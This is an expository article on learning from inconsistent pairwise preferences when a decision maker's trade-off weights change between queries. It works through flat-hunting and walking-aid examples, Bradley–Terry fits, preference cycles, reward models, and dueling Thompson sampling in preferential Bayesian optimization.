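# Learning from inconsistent pairwise preferences: when no single utility explains a decision maker's choices

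## What a single utility is supposed to explain

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that infers what people want from their choices, most often between two options. Recommender systems, robot controllers and chatbots all use it. Most of its methods assume that each option has a hidden number, called its utility, and that people tend to pick the option with the higher number. This assumption can fail when someone judges by several criteria and does not always weigh them the same way.

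Suppose a woman looking for a flat cares about the rent and the commute. On Monday an agent asks whether she prefers a cheap flat on Mill Lane, an hour from work, or an expensive one on Station Road, ten minutes away. She has just paid her bills and picks Mill Lane. When the agent asks again on Thursday, she has spent the evening on a stalled train and picks Station Road. Her answer changed because the commute mattered more to her on Thursday, not because the flats had changed or she had made a mistake.

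She is the *decision maker*, a term that also covers a group answering together or a pool of paid raters. Each question the agent asks is a *query*.

### Objectives, weights and two ways of combining them

An *objective* is a criterion on which every option has a score. With m objectives, option x has scores f(x) = (f_1(x), …, f_m(x)), and higher is better. Suppose we score each flat by how many points it falls short of the best flat on the market, so that zero is a perfect score. Mill Lane scores (−1, −9) on rent and commute, Station Road scores (−9, −1), and a middling flat on Park Street scores (−6, −6).

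An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. All three flats are Pareto-optimal. A slightly more expensive flat next door to the one on Mill Lane, at (−2, −9), would not be, because the Mill Lane flat has the same commute and lower rent.

*Trade-off weights* are non-negative numbers θ_1, …, θ_m that sum to one and say how much each objective counts in a judgement. The flat hunter might put 0.7 on rent and 0.3 on the commute on Monday, and the reverse on Thursday. To get from weights to a choice she also needs a *scalarization*, a formula that turns the scores y of an option into one number. The simplest is the weighted sum:

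Σ_j θ_j y_j

On Monday, Mill Lane comes to 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−9) = −3.4 and Station Road to 0.7 × (−9) + 0.3 × (−1) = −6.6. On Thursday the totals are swapped, and her answer reverses.

If every weight is positive, the option with the best weighted sum is always Pareto-optimal, but some Pareto-optimal options may not have the best weighted sum under any weights. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives a form of convexity as the usual condition for every Pareto-optimal option to be best under some weights, and notes that many applications do not meet it. Park Street, the compromise flat, totals −6 whatever the weights, while the better of the other two never falls below −5, so a judge using weighted sums never chooses Park Street when all three flats are on offer. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns of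 this tendency towards extreme solutions when the shape of the trade-off is unknown in advance.

The augmented Chebyshev scalarization does reach the compromise:

s(y;θ) = min_j θ_j y_j + ρ Σ_j θ_j y_j

Here ρ is a small positive constant, say 0.05. At equal weights Park Street gets min(−3, −3) + 0.05 × (−6) = −3.3, and Mill Lane gets min(−0.5, −4.5) + 0.05 × (−5) = −4.75, so Park Street wins. The minimum rates an option by its worst weighted score. The ρ term settles near-ties, putting Mill Lane ahead of its more expensive neighbour when the long commute is the worst score of both. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Astudillo, Li and colleagues, 2024) relies on the classical result that this formula's best option is Pareto-optimal and that, if ρ is small enough, every Pareto-optimal option is the best one for some choice of weights.

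| Flat | Weighted sum, rent weight 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Chebyshev, rent weight 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane (−1, −9) | −3.40 | −5.00 | −6.60 | −2.87 | −4.75 | −6.63 |
| Station Road (−9, −1) | −6.60 | −5.00 | −3.40 | −6.63 | −4.75 | −2.87 |
| Park Street (−6, −6) | −6.00 | −6.00 | −6.00 | −4.50 | −3.30 | −4.50 |

In the Chebyshev form, a weight shows how much an objective counts only relative to a zero point. Adding ten points to every score leaves each weighted-sum comparison unchanged but reverses Monday's Chebyshev comparison, with Mill Lane now getting 0.63 and Station Road 0.87. This happens because, when scores are positive, a large weight raises an objective's weighted score above the minimum, so an objective with a small weight determines the result. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a language-model interface for optimization software, gives a closely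 related formula that makes the zero point explicit. It first subtracts a reference point, which is the level the decision maker hopes to reach on each objective.

In *ParetoChat*, a user at the delivery company JET asked the interface for ways of assigning 349 orders to 284 couriers, and the weights on the objectives changed between requests. The first request, for a balanced solution, produced equal weights on three kinds of delay and travel time. The second gave delivery delay the most weight, the third put five sixths of the weight on the couriers' travel time to the pickup, and later requests produced weights between these. This is weak evidence of inconsistent preference, since the user was exploring what was possible and the software chose the weights. *ParetoChat* also cites older experience and experiments with human subjects, by Korhonen and Wallenius (1997), in which decision makers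 returned to alternatives they had discarded and learned their preferences along the way.

### Utility and noise

A utility u gives each option one number, with u(x) > u(x′) whenever the decision maker prefers x to x′. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) states exactly when such a function exists for a finite set of options. The preference must be asymmetric, meaning that the decision maker never prefers both x to x′ and x′ to x. It must also be negatively transitive, meaning that if x is better than y, then any third option z is worse than x, better than y, or both. Only the order of the numbers is meaningful, because any increasing transformation of u represents the same preference.

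By Thursday the flat hunter has broken asymmetry, so on a literal reading she has no utility at all. The standard repair is to let her make errors. Under the *logistic likelihood*, also called the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that she picks x over x′ is

P(x over x′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(x′))/λ))

where λ > 0 is the noise scale. A utility gap of 1 at noise scale 1 gives 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and no gap gives a coin toss. On this account her reversal is unremarkable: the two flats are close in utility, and on one of the two days the error went the other way.

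Noise also makes the size of a utility gap meaningful, which it wasn't before. The log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the opposite choice) equal the utility gap divided by λ. Adding a constant to every utility still leaves the log-odds unchanged, as does doubling both the utilities and λ.

The formula follows from a story about how people choose. Suppose that at each query the decision maker perceives u(x) + ε and u(x′) + ε′ and takes the larger, where ε and ε′ are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, for which P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−exp(−t/λ)). Put E = exp(−ε/λ). Then P(E > t) = exp(−t), so E is an exponential waiting time with rate 1. The larger perceived utility belongs to the option with the smaller value of exp(−(u + ε)/λ) = E·exp(−u/λ), and that is a waiting time with rate exp(u/λ). So the choice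 is a race between two exponential clocks, and the chance that a clock rings first is its share of the total rate:

P(x over x′) = exp(u(x)/λ) / (exp(u(x)/λ) + exp(u(x′)/λ))

Divide top and bottom by the numerator and the logistic likelihood appears. The argument works unchanged for more than two options.

*Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) credits Holman and Marley with showing that Gumbel noise leads to logistic choice, and McFadden (1974) with showing the converse. McFadden assumed that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available, and showed that the noise must then be Gumbel. Gaussian noise gives a slightly different curve, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes. People mostly choose Gumbel noise for convenience. *Gibbs Sampling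 with People* (2020), for example, justifies it as close to Gaussian and easier to work with.

### Reward models and Gaussian processes

The best-known use of the logistic likelihood today is in training chatbots. It is used to fit a *reward model*, a utility for text, to the choices of raters who see a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how this is commonly done. Engineers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that yields a single number r, and train the network to minimize the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is the logistic function. This loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this logistic regression on reward differences and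 cautions against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. When raters disagree, the score also depends on how the fitting procedure combines their choices. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, denies that pooled comparisons recover any neutral human preference.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training also penalizes the language model for drifting from the starting model, since it could otherwise find text that scores well without being good. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". He describes RLHF as one of several stages in current practice, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks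 with checkable results.

With only a few dozen comparisons, researchers often use a *Gaussian process* instead of a large network. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions that treats the utilities of any finite set of options as jointly Gaussian, with correlations that shrink as the options become less alike. Benavoli and Azzimonti's running example is room temperature, with 19 comparisons among whole-degree temperatures from 10 to 25 °C. Under a common choice of correlation function with a length scale of two degrees, utilities one degree apart have a correlation of 0.88, and those six degrees apart have a correlation of 0.01. An answer about 19 °C therefore gives a good deal of information about 20 °C and almost none about 13 °C. Conditioning on the answers gives an estimate of the utility at every temperature and a margin of uncertainty, which is wide where there are no comparisons.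 An algorithm can use that margin to choose the next query. Because the data are comparisons, the exact posterior distribution is not Gaussian, so in practice software approximates it.

### Noise in the utility, or in the weights

Both tools usually assume one fixed utility, with errors around it. Economists have long known that the utility itself could instead be random, and *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes models of this kind from models that add independent errors to a fixed utility. This distinction is easy to overlook because there is a second question about where noise enters, and both answers to it leave the preference fixed. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) contrasts errors in a person's response with errors in the utility behind it, and its null hypothesis is a stable underlying preference.

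*Weight switching* moves the randomness into the trade-off. The scores f stay fixed, the decision maker draws new weights θ for each query, and she then applies the scalarization without error:

P(x over x′) = the probability, over θ, that s(f(x);θ) exceeds s(f(x′);θ)

Astudillo and colleagues simulate a decision maker whose weights change in this way, with some added noise, and note that in general no single objective function can encode the answers. The same formula gives the choice probabilities for a pool of raters who each have their own fixed weights, if each query goes to a rater picked at random. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write choice probabilities in a more general form, as an average over "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an answer but that the learner does not observe. Ordinary noise on a fixed utility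 is also a special case of this form.

The two accounts differ in how randomness affects the options. Gumbel noise is drawn independently for each option, while a change of weights shifts all the options together. On a day when the decision maker cares more about the commute, for example, every distant flat becomes less attractive.

Suppose the flat hunter uses the weighted sum and her rent weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. She prefers Mill Lane to Park Street whenever the weight exceeds 3/8, which happens 62.5% of the time. By symmetry, she also prefers Station Road to Park Street 62.5% of the time, and she chooses Mill Lane over Station Road half the time. (Under the Chebyshev form, with the same distribution of weights, she prefers Mill Lane to Park Street only 41% of the time, so the scalarization matters as much as the weights.) A fixed utility with logistic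 noise reproduces the weighted-sum figures exactly if Mill Lane and Station Road have utility 0.51, Park Street has utility 0, and λ is 1. An analyst who asked only about these three flats could not tell which account is true, however many queries they made.

The dearer flat next door to Mill Lane beats Park Street when the rent weight exceeds 3/7, which is 57% of the time, so its logistic utility is 0.29. Mill Lane's utility is 0.22 higher, so the logistic model predicts that she will choose Mill Lane over its neighbour 56% of the time. She does so every time, because no positive weight on rent can favour paying more for the same commute. The fitted probabilities are wrong, but her majority choices still form a single order, with Mill Lane and Station Road tied at the top. With a third criterion, her majority choices can form a cycle, which no single order can represent.

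## Three designs and three criteria: when switching weights rules out a single utility

Weight switching can conflict with a single utility in three ways. The most serious is a cycle, and the mildest is a reversal on a repeated query, which logistic noise explains. In the intermediate case, the majority relation has a clear order, but no utility reproduces the decision maker's choice probabilities.

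### Reversals on a repeated query

Suppose the agent asks the flat hunter to choose between Mill Lane and Station Road 20 times, and she picks Mill Lane 14 times. With the noise scale λ set to 1, a utility gap of ln(14/6) ≈ 0.85 reproduces that proportion exactly. Any proportion strictly between 0 and 1 can be reproduced by some utility gap, so repeating one query cannot show whether her reversals come from errors or from changing weights.

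Adding options cannot contradict the model until the comparisons form a loop. If she compares Mill Lane with Park Street and Park Street with Station Road, the agent can set Park Street's utility to zero and calculate the other two utilities from the log-odds. Only the remaining comparison, between Mill Lane and Station Road, can contradict the model. The log-odds of Mill Lane over Station Road must equal the log-odds of Mill Lane over Park Street plus the log-odds of Park Street over Station Road.

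Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this additivity requirement to Good (1955) and show that it implies the logistic model. For a finite set of options, we can prove this by choosing any option o and defining u(x) as λ times the log-odds of x over o. If log-odds add up, the log-odds of x over y equal those of x over o plus those of o over y, which is (u(x) − u(y))/λ. So when all the choice probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, one utility with logistic noise fits them exactly if and only if the log-odds add up on every triple of options.

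The *cycle sum* measures how far a triple is from meeting this condition. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, define it as the log-odds of A over B, plus those of B over C, plus those of C over A. Under a logistic utility the three terms are u(A) − u(B), u(B) − u(C) and u(C) − u(A), each divided by λ, so they sum to zero. Similarly, if exchange rates are consistent, changing pounds into euros, euros into dollars and dollars back into pounds returns the original amount. For the three flats under the weighted sum, the log-odds from Mill Lane to Park Street to Station Road and back are 0.51, −0.51 and 0. These sum to zero, which is why a logistic utility fitted them perfectly.

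### A clear order with the wrong probabilities

The logistic model already gave the wrong frequency for the flat hunter choosing Mill Lane over its more expensive neighbour. A starker case has two objectives and the options X = (1, 0), Y = (0, 1) and X+ = (1.01, 0.01), which is slightly better than X on both objectives. The decision maker uses a weighted sum, with weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, where w is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The totals are w for X, w + 0.01 for X+ and 1 − w for Y.

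She prefers X+ to X at every weight. She prefers X to Y when w is above 0.5, which happens 50% of the time, and X+ to Y when w is above 0.495, which happens 50.5% of the time. Her majority relation puts X+ on top with X and Y tied below it, and a single utility can match that order. But the even split between X and Y forces their utilities to be equal, which puts X+ the same distance above both. She should then choose X+ over X exactly as often as she chooses it over Y, yet she chooses it over X 100% of the time and over Y 50.5% of the time. This argument does not depend on the shape of the logistic curve, so the same problem arises with Gaussian noise and with any other model in which the choice probability depends only on the utility gap.

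Psychologists and biologists use three increasingly strict criteria to test whether choice probabilities are consistent with an order. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how roundworms choose between odours, gives the usual definitions. Suppose an animal chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires it to choose A over C at least half the time. The moderate version requires the probability of choosing A over C to be at least as high as the smaller of the other two probabilities, and the strong version at least as high as the larger. A fixed utility with independent noise satisfies the strong version, because the utility gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C. If A, B and C are X+, X and Y, the 50.5% figure for choosing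 X+ over Y meets the weak and moderate criteria but fails the strong one.

A logistic model will still return utilities for these data. If the learner sees each pair equally often, setting the derivative of the likelihood to zero shows that, at the best fit, each option's predicted probabilities of beating the others have the same sum as its actual probabilities. The fitted utilities here are about 0.77 for X+, 0 for Y and −0.75 for X.

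| Query | Actual probability | Best logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| X+ over X | 100% | 82% |
| X+ over Y | 50.5% | 68% |
| X over Y | 50% | 32% |

Because she is certain about X+ and X, the fit assigns them a large difference in utility, although the difference is tiny. It then has to place X+ and X far apart on either side of Y, which makes its predictions wrong for two comparisons that were close to 50/50.

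If Y is slightly better, the fit also gets the order wrong. With Y at (0, 1.05), the decision maker prefers it to X+ 50.7% of the time and to X 51.2% of the time, so Y wins a majority against each. But Y's two probabilities add up to 1.02, while those of X+ add up to 1.49. When the learner sees each pair equally often, the fitted utilities follow the order of these totals, so X+ still has the highest fitted utility.

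Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, found the same failure in games. The Elo system rates chess players with the logistic formula. In their example, player 1 beats players 2 and 3 with probability γ, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ, both above one half. When γ is close to one half and δ is close to 1, the fitted ratings put player 2 above player 1. The win probabilities add up to 2γ for player 1 and 1 − γ + δ for player 2, so player 2 is wrongly rated higher once δ exceeds 3γ − 1. If γ is 55%, δ only has to exceed 65%.

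### A cycle among three designs

Suppose a clinic is choosing between three designs for a powered walking aid, and it scores each design from 1 to 3 on three criteria.

| Design | Comfort | Battery life | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each design is best on one criterion, second on another and worst on the third, so all three are Pareto-optimal. For each query, the clinic draws its weights (θ_1, θ_2, θ_3) uniformly from all non-negative triples that sum to one. Astudillo and colleagues draw their simulated decision maker's weights in the same way.

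Under the weighted sum, A's total minus B's is θ_1 − 2θ_2 + θ_3. Because the weights sum to one, this equals 1 − 3θ_2, so A beats B whenever battery life gets less than a third of the weight. The possible weights form a triangle with a corner for each criterion. The weights with θ_2 above 1/3 form a smaller triangle at the battery corner, with sides two thirds as long and therefore 4/9 of the area, so A beats B with probability 1 − 4/9 = 5/9. B beats C whenever speed gets less than a third of the weight, and C beats A whenever comfort gets less than a third. Each of these also has probability 5/9, so the majority relation is a cycle.

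For any fixed weights, the clinic ranks all three designs and its answers are consistent with one another. The cycle appears because the weights change between queries, so the answers come from different rankings. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each have probability 2/9, and the other three each have probability 1/9.

With the Chebyshev scalarization the cycle is slightly stronger. Take ρ close enough to zero to ignore, so that a design's score is its smallest weighted score. Computing the probabilities over the triangle directly is awkward, but exponential variables make it easy. If E_1, E_2 and E_3 are independent exponential variables with rate 1, dividing each by their sum gives weights that are uniform on the triangle. The division shrinks every design's score by the same factor and cannot affect which is larger, so it can be left out:

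score of A = min(3E_1, E_2, 2E_3)

score of B = min(2E_1, 3E_2, E_3)

The design with the smallest of these six numbers loses. The smaller number is always B's 2E_1 on comfort, A's E_2 on battery life and B's E_3 on speed, so the result depends on which of these three exponential variables is smallest, as in the derivation of the logistic formula. Doubling an exponential variable halves its rate, so the rates are 1/2, 1 and 1. A loses only if E_2 is the smallest, which has probability 1/(1/2 + 1 + 1) = 0.4. So A beats B with probability 0.6, and by the symmetry of the scores, B beats C and C beats A with the same probability.

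Although the Chebyshev form depends on where the scores have their zero, the cycle runs in the same direction if the clinic instead records shortfalls from a perfect 3. A then becomes (0, −2, −1), and the three probabilities become 7/12.

### What the logistic model learns from a cycle

Suppose a learner sees many answers from the clinic, with each pair of designs compared equally often. Each design beats one rival with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, so its win probabilities sum to 1. Because all three designs have the same total, the fitted model must give them equal utilities. It therefore predicts that either design in a pair will be chosen with probability 0.5, even though the clinic favors one design in every pair.

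The loss is also a weak warning sign. A model that treats every comparison as a coin toss has an average logistic loss of ln 2 = 0.693 nats, a nat being the unit of information when logarithms are natural. A model using the true probabilities would still have a loss of 0.673 nats because the answers are random, so the excess is about 0.02 nats per comparison. Dong and colleagues show that, in general, the excess is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions) from the true choice probabilities to the fitted ones.

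| Options | Cycle sum | Does the majority relation have an order? | Excess loss per comparison (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three flats, weighted sum | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| X+, X and Y | Infinite | Yes | 0.11 |
| Three designs, weighted sum | 3 ln 1.25 = 0.67 | No | 0.006 |
| Three designs, Chebyshev | 3 ln 1.5 = 1.22 | No | 0.02 |

So the logistic model fits the designs far better than it fits X+, X and Y, even though only X+, X and Y have an order to find. A low loss shows that the predicted probabilities are close to the true ones, and a meaningless ranking can easily achieve this when all the true probabilities are near one half.

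The cycle sum does not distinguish the cases either. The sum for X+, X and Y is infinite because she never chooses X over X+. If she mistakenly chose X 1% of the time, the sum would still be about 4.6, well above that of either cycle. A non-zero cycle sum rules out an exact logistic utility, but a cycle also requires all three log-odds to have the same sign. Dong and colleagues use the cycle sum to put a lower bound on the excess loss of reward models.

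A researcher who suspects a cycle can test the logistic model against one with a free probability for each pair. To have an 80% chance of rejecting the logistic model at the 5% level, a likelihood-ratio test needs about 200 answers in total for the 0.6 cycle and more than 600 for the 5/9 cycle. With a few dozen comparisons, the usual number when a person answers one query at a time, the test would probably miss either cycle.

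If the learner sees some pairs more often than others, the fit produces a ranking that depends on the choice of queries. Suppose the learner asks the clinic only about A against B and B against C. Both log-odds are ln 1.5, so a utility that ranks A first, B second and C third fits exactly. If the learner asks only about B against C and C against A, a utility that ranks B first, C second and A third fits exactly too. Even if the learner asks about all three pairs, asking about C against A half as often as the others puts A first and C last, with a utility gap of about 0.1 between neighbours.

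Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove the general version of this for chess ratings. When "more likely to win against" is not transitive, the estimated ratings depend on who plays whom. They also prove that there is still exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero, and that this set is the maximum-likelihood estimate. An algorithm trained on cyclic answers can therefore settle on a single set of ratings without any sign of a problem.

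### Why the cycle needs a third criterion

With two objectives and noise-free answers, switching weights under the weighted sum cannot produce a cycle. Let w be the weight on the first objective. The difference between two options' totals is linear in w, so it changes sign at most once. For each pair, either one option wins at every weight, or one wins below a single threshold and the other wins above it.

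Now take the median weight m, chosen so that at least half of the draws are at or below m and at least half are at or above it. Whichever option wins at m also wins all the way from m to one end of the range, and so wins at least half the time. The majority relation therefore agrees with the ranking at m, which comes from a single score and cannot contain a cycle. (Two options that tie exactly at m also tie in the majority relation, or one of them wins at least half the time whichever way the ties fall; no cycle can come from such pairs.)

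For the flat hunter, the order therefore depends only on the median of her rent weight. If the median is 0.4, the majority relation puts Station Road first, Mill Lane second and Park Street last, however widely her weights vary around it.

This result first appeared in social choice theory, which studies how groups combine their members' rankings. A group has *single-crossing* preferences if its members can stand in a line so that, for every pair of options, everyone who prefers one stands to the left of everyone who prefers the other. *Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences* (2015) credits Rothstein (1991) with proving that such a group has a representative voter whose strict preferences match the majority's. With an odd number of voters, this is the middle voter. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) shows that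 m options allow at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 different rankings in a single-crossing group, so three options allow at most four of the six possible rankings. The walking-aid clinic uses all six. Three weights that sum to one leave two free to vary, so the weightings no longer lie on a line and none is in the middle.

The same argument works for the Chebyshev form when the scores are shortfalls, as they were for the flats, because each pair still has only one threshold. With positive scores, the argument holds for the plain minimum, but the ρ term can make a pair flip again at weights very close to 0 or 1. For small ρ, these extra flips affect only a small fraction of the weights, so they matter only when the majority is close to an even split.

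Noise is a more serious exception. Suppose the options are A = (0, 4), B = (1, 2) and C = (2, 0), and the decision maker puts all her weight on the first objective 60% of the time and on the second 40% of the time, then answers with logistic noise at scale 1. On the first objective, C leads B by 1 and B leads A by 1. On the second, A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2. She chooses A over B with probability 0.6 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 0.88 = 0.51, and B over C with the same probability. But she chooses C over A with probability 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.54.

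This is a weak cycle with only two objectives. Between neighbours, the less frequent weighting determines her majority choice because its gaps are larger and her answers under it are more reliable. Between A and C, her answers are fairly reliable under both weightings, so the more frequent one determines the majority choice. Without noise, she would prefer C to B and B to A 60% of the time.

### How strong a cycle can be

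Whatever the scalarization, a decision maker who draws weights and then answers without error is drawing a ranking, provided that ties have probability zero. This puts a limit on cycles. Any strict ranking of A, B and C agrees with at least one of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", and with at most two, since all three together would be a cycle. Averaging over rankings gives the *triangle condition*:

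1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The sum is 5/3 for the three designs under weighted sums and 1.8 under the Chebyshev minimum. If the three probabilities are equal, none can exceed 2/3. Dong and colleagues introduce the cycle sum with an example in which all three equal 2/3. This corresponds to drawing the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each, which is Condorcet's voting paradox. If someone chose A over B, B over C and C over A 80% of the time each, switching weights could not explain her choices. She might instead be judging each pair by the criterion on which the two designs differ most.

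Neither the triangle condition nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other, as Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) note in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, which applies both to language models' choices between gambles. The three designs satisfy the triangle condition but have no majority order. Conversely, suppose someone chooses A over B 95% of the time, B over C 95% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. Her majority choices rank A first, B second and C third, but the sum is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.40 = 2.30, which violates the triangle condition, so she cannot be drawing rankings at random.

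Passing the triangle test is weak evidence for weight switching specifically. According to *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015), Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that random utility models of binary choice predict exactly the probabilities that come from mixtures of rankings. Logistic noise on a fixed utility is one such model, so it passes the test too. Any mixture of rankings can also be rewritten as weight switching, by giving each ranking its own objective that scores the options in that order and putting all the weight on one objective at a time. Without independent knowledge of the objectives, a theory of changing weights therefore predicts nothing beyond a mixture of rankings.

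For up to five options, the triangle conditions on all the triples are a complete test of whether such a mixture exists. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies this test to people's repeated choices among five items. With more options, further conditions are needed, and *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022) notes that a manageable list of them appears out of reach because a related problem is computationally hard.

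In a longer cycle, each preference can hold much more than 2/3 of the time. If ten options are arranged in a ring, and the decision maker starts at a random option each time and ranks the rest in order around the ring, she prefers each option to the next one 90% of the time. She reverses a neighbouring pair only when she starts at the second of the two.

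## A simulated decision maker whose weights change at every query

An engineer who tunes a machine to someone's taste has to turn that person's answers into a design, even when no single utility fits them. Astudillo and colleagues studied this problem with a simulated decision maker who draws new trade-off weights at every query. Their six test problems include the gait of a walking exoskeleton and the controller of a self-driving car. On all six, a standard method that fits one utility to the answers did worse than a new method that uses separate questions about each objective. But the methods differ in more than how they handle changing weights, so part of the gap would probably remain if the weights never changed.

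### Searching by comparison

*Bayesian optimization* finds the best design when each test is slow or expensive. An algorithm fits a probabilistic model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. In *preferential Bayesian optimization*, each test yields a choice between designs instead of a score. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) gives the example of searching for the best avocado toast. Scoring a toast is hard, so the search relies on comparisons, and it should need few of them because each one requires eating.

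*Dueling Thompson sampling* is a rule for choosing the queries. It repeats four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to all the answers so far, using the logistic likelihood. This gives a posterior distribution over utility functions.
2. Draw one utility function at random from the posterior and find the design that maximizes it.
3. Draw a second function independently and find its best design.
4. Ask the decision maker which of the two designs she prefers, and add her answer to the data.

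For each place in the query, the rule therefore picks a design with probability equal to its current posterior probability of being the best. Suppose there are only three designs, A, B and C, with posterior probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The rule then compares A with B 36% of the time, A with C 12% and B with C 6%. The rest of the time it draws the same design twice, which rarely happens when designs vary continuously. As evidence accumulates, the queries concentrate on the few designs that could still be best.

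*Duel-Evolve* (2026) describes a closely related rule for searching among a language model's outputs, with a language model as the judge. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017) has a rule with almost the same name, but that rule picks the first design by its average chance of beating the others under the sampled function.

The theory behind these methods assumes that a utility exists. Astudillo and colleagues prove that, with finitely many designs and a utility drawn from the prior, dueling Thompson sampling eventually identifies the best design with certainty, but they don't show how quickly. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) address speed for other algorithms under the same logistic model in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*. They show that the total loss from showing inferior designs over T queries grows no faster than √(Γ(T)T), where Γ(T) measures how complicated the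 utility function can be. Neither result covers a decision maker whose answers come from changing weights.

### One answer from changing weights

Astudillo and colleagues call their simulated case PBO-DTS-IF, where IF stands for "inconsistent feedback". At query n, the simulation draws trade-off weights θ_n uniformly, as the clinic did when it compared walking aids. It adds independent Gumbel noise to each design's score on each objective, applies the augmented Chebyshev scalarization to the noisy scores, and returns the design with the highest result:

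answer = the design x_i with the largest s(f(x_i) + ε_i; θ_n)

The learner receives only this answer. It fits one Gaussian process with a logistic likelihood to all the answers, as if they came from a fixed utility, and chooses the next query by dueling Thompson sampling.

There are three arguments that changing the weights at every query is realistic. First, engineers often apply single-utility methods to problems with several conflicting objectives, so the decision maker has to combine them in her head. For example, the wearer of an exoskeleton wants comfort and the technician wants the battery to last, but with a single-utility method they must agree on one answer every time. Second, changing weights imitate someone who wants to explore the trade-off before committing. Third, the simulated decision maker's answers remain sensible because she still favors designs that score well on every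 objective.

These are reasons to expect some switching, but they don't support this particular amount. With two objectives and uniform draws, a quarter of the time the weight on the first objective changes by more than half its range between consecutive queries. A wearer and a technician who argue over each answer might settle on much steadier weights, or might take turns.

With one objective, the simulated answers follow the logistic model exactly, since the only possible weight is 1 and the noise is Gumbel. With two objectives they can be far from it, as the test problem DTLZ2 shows. DTLZ2 is a standard function with three design variables, each between 0 and 1. With the signs turned so that higher is better, its two objectives are

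y_1 = −(1 + g) cos(πx_1/2)

y_2 = −(1 + g) sin(πx_1/2)

where g = (x_2 − 0.5)² + (x_3 − 0.5)². Setting x_2 and x_3 to 0.5 makes g zero and gives the Pareto-optimal designs, which form a quarter circle from (−1, 0) to (0, −1). The variable x_1 sets the position on this arc, from 0° to 90°.

Leave out the noise and the small ρ term, and take two designs on the arc at angles a and b, with a smaller than b. The design at a wins when θ_1 cos a is less than (1 − θ_1) sin b. With uniform weights this has probability

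P(a over b) = sin b / (sin b + cos a)

Here is how often three rivals beat the design at 20°, which scores (−0.94, −0.34):

| Rival | Scores | Chance that she prefers the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 25° | (−0.91, −0.42) | 69% |
| 45° | (−0.71, −0.71) | 57% |
| 70° | (−0.34, −0.94) | 50% |

The nearest rival wins most often because the decision maker prefers a small step towards the middle of the arc under every weighting that places her favorite design further along, and many weightings do. A long step goes too far under some of them.

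No logistic utility model can reproduce this pattern. She prefers the design at 45° to the one at 25° in 56% of queries, so utility would have to rise from 20° to 25° and again from 25° to 45°. Adding the log-odds of those two steps predicts that she prefers the design at 45° to the one at 20° in 74% of queries, but she does so in only 57%. The learner estimates the noise scale λ from the data, but raising λ moves the predictions for both near and distant pairs of designs toward 50%, when only the predictions for distant pairs should change.

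The noise also enters at a different point than in the logistic model. Apart from the ρ term, the Chebyshev formula takes a minimum, so its value includes the noise on only one objective, multiplied by that objective's weight. Even a decision maker with fixed weights would therefore depart a little from the logistic curve, although she would still have a stable utility.

### One answer per objective

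Astudillo and colleagues propose an alternative called *dueling scalarized Thompson sampling*, or DSTS. The decision maker looks at the same two designs but gives a separate answer for each objective, such as which gait is more comfortable and which uses less energy. The algorithm fits a separate Gaussian process with a logistic likelihood to the answers on each objective. If an objective can be measured directly, as energy use can, the algorithm uses the measurements instead of answers.

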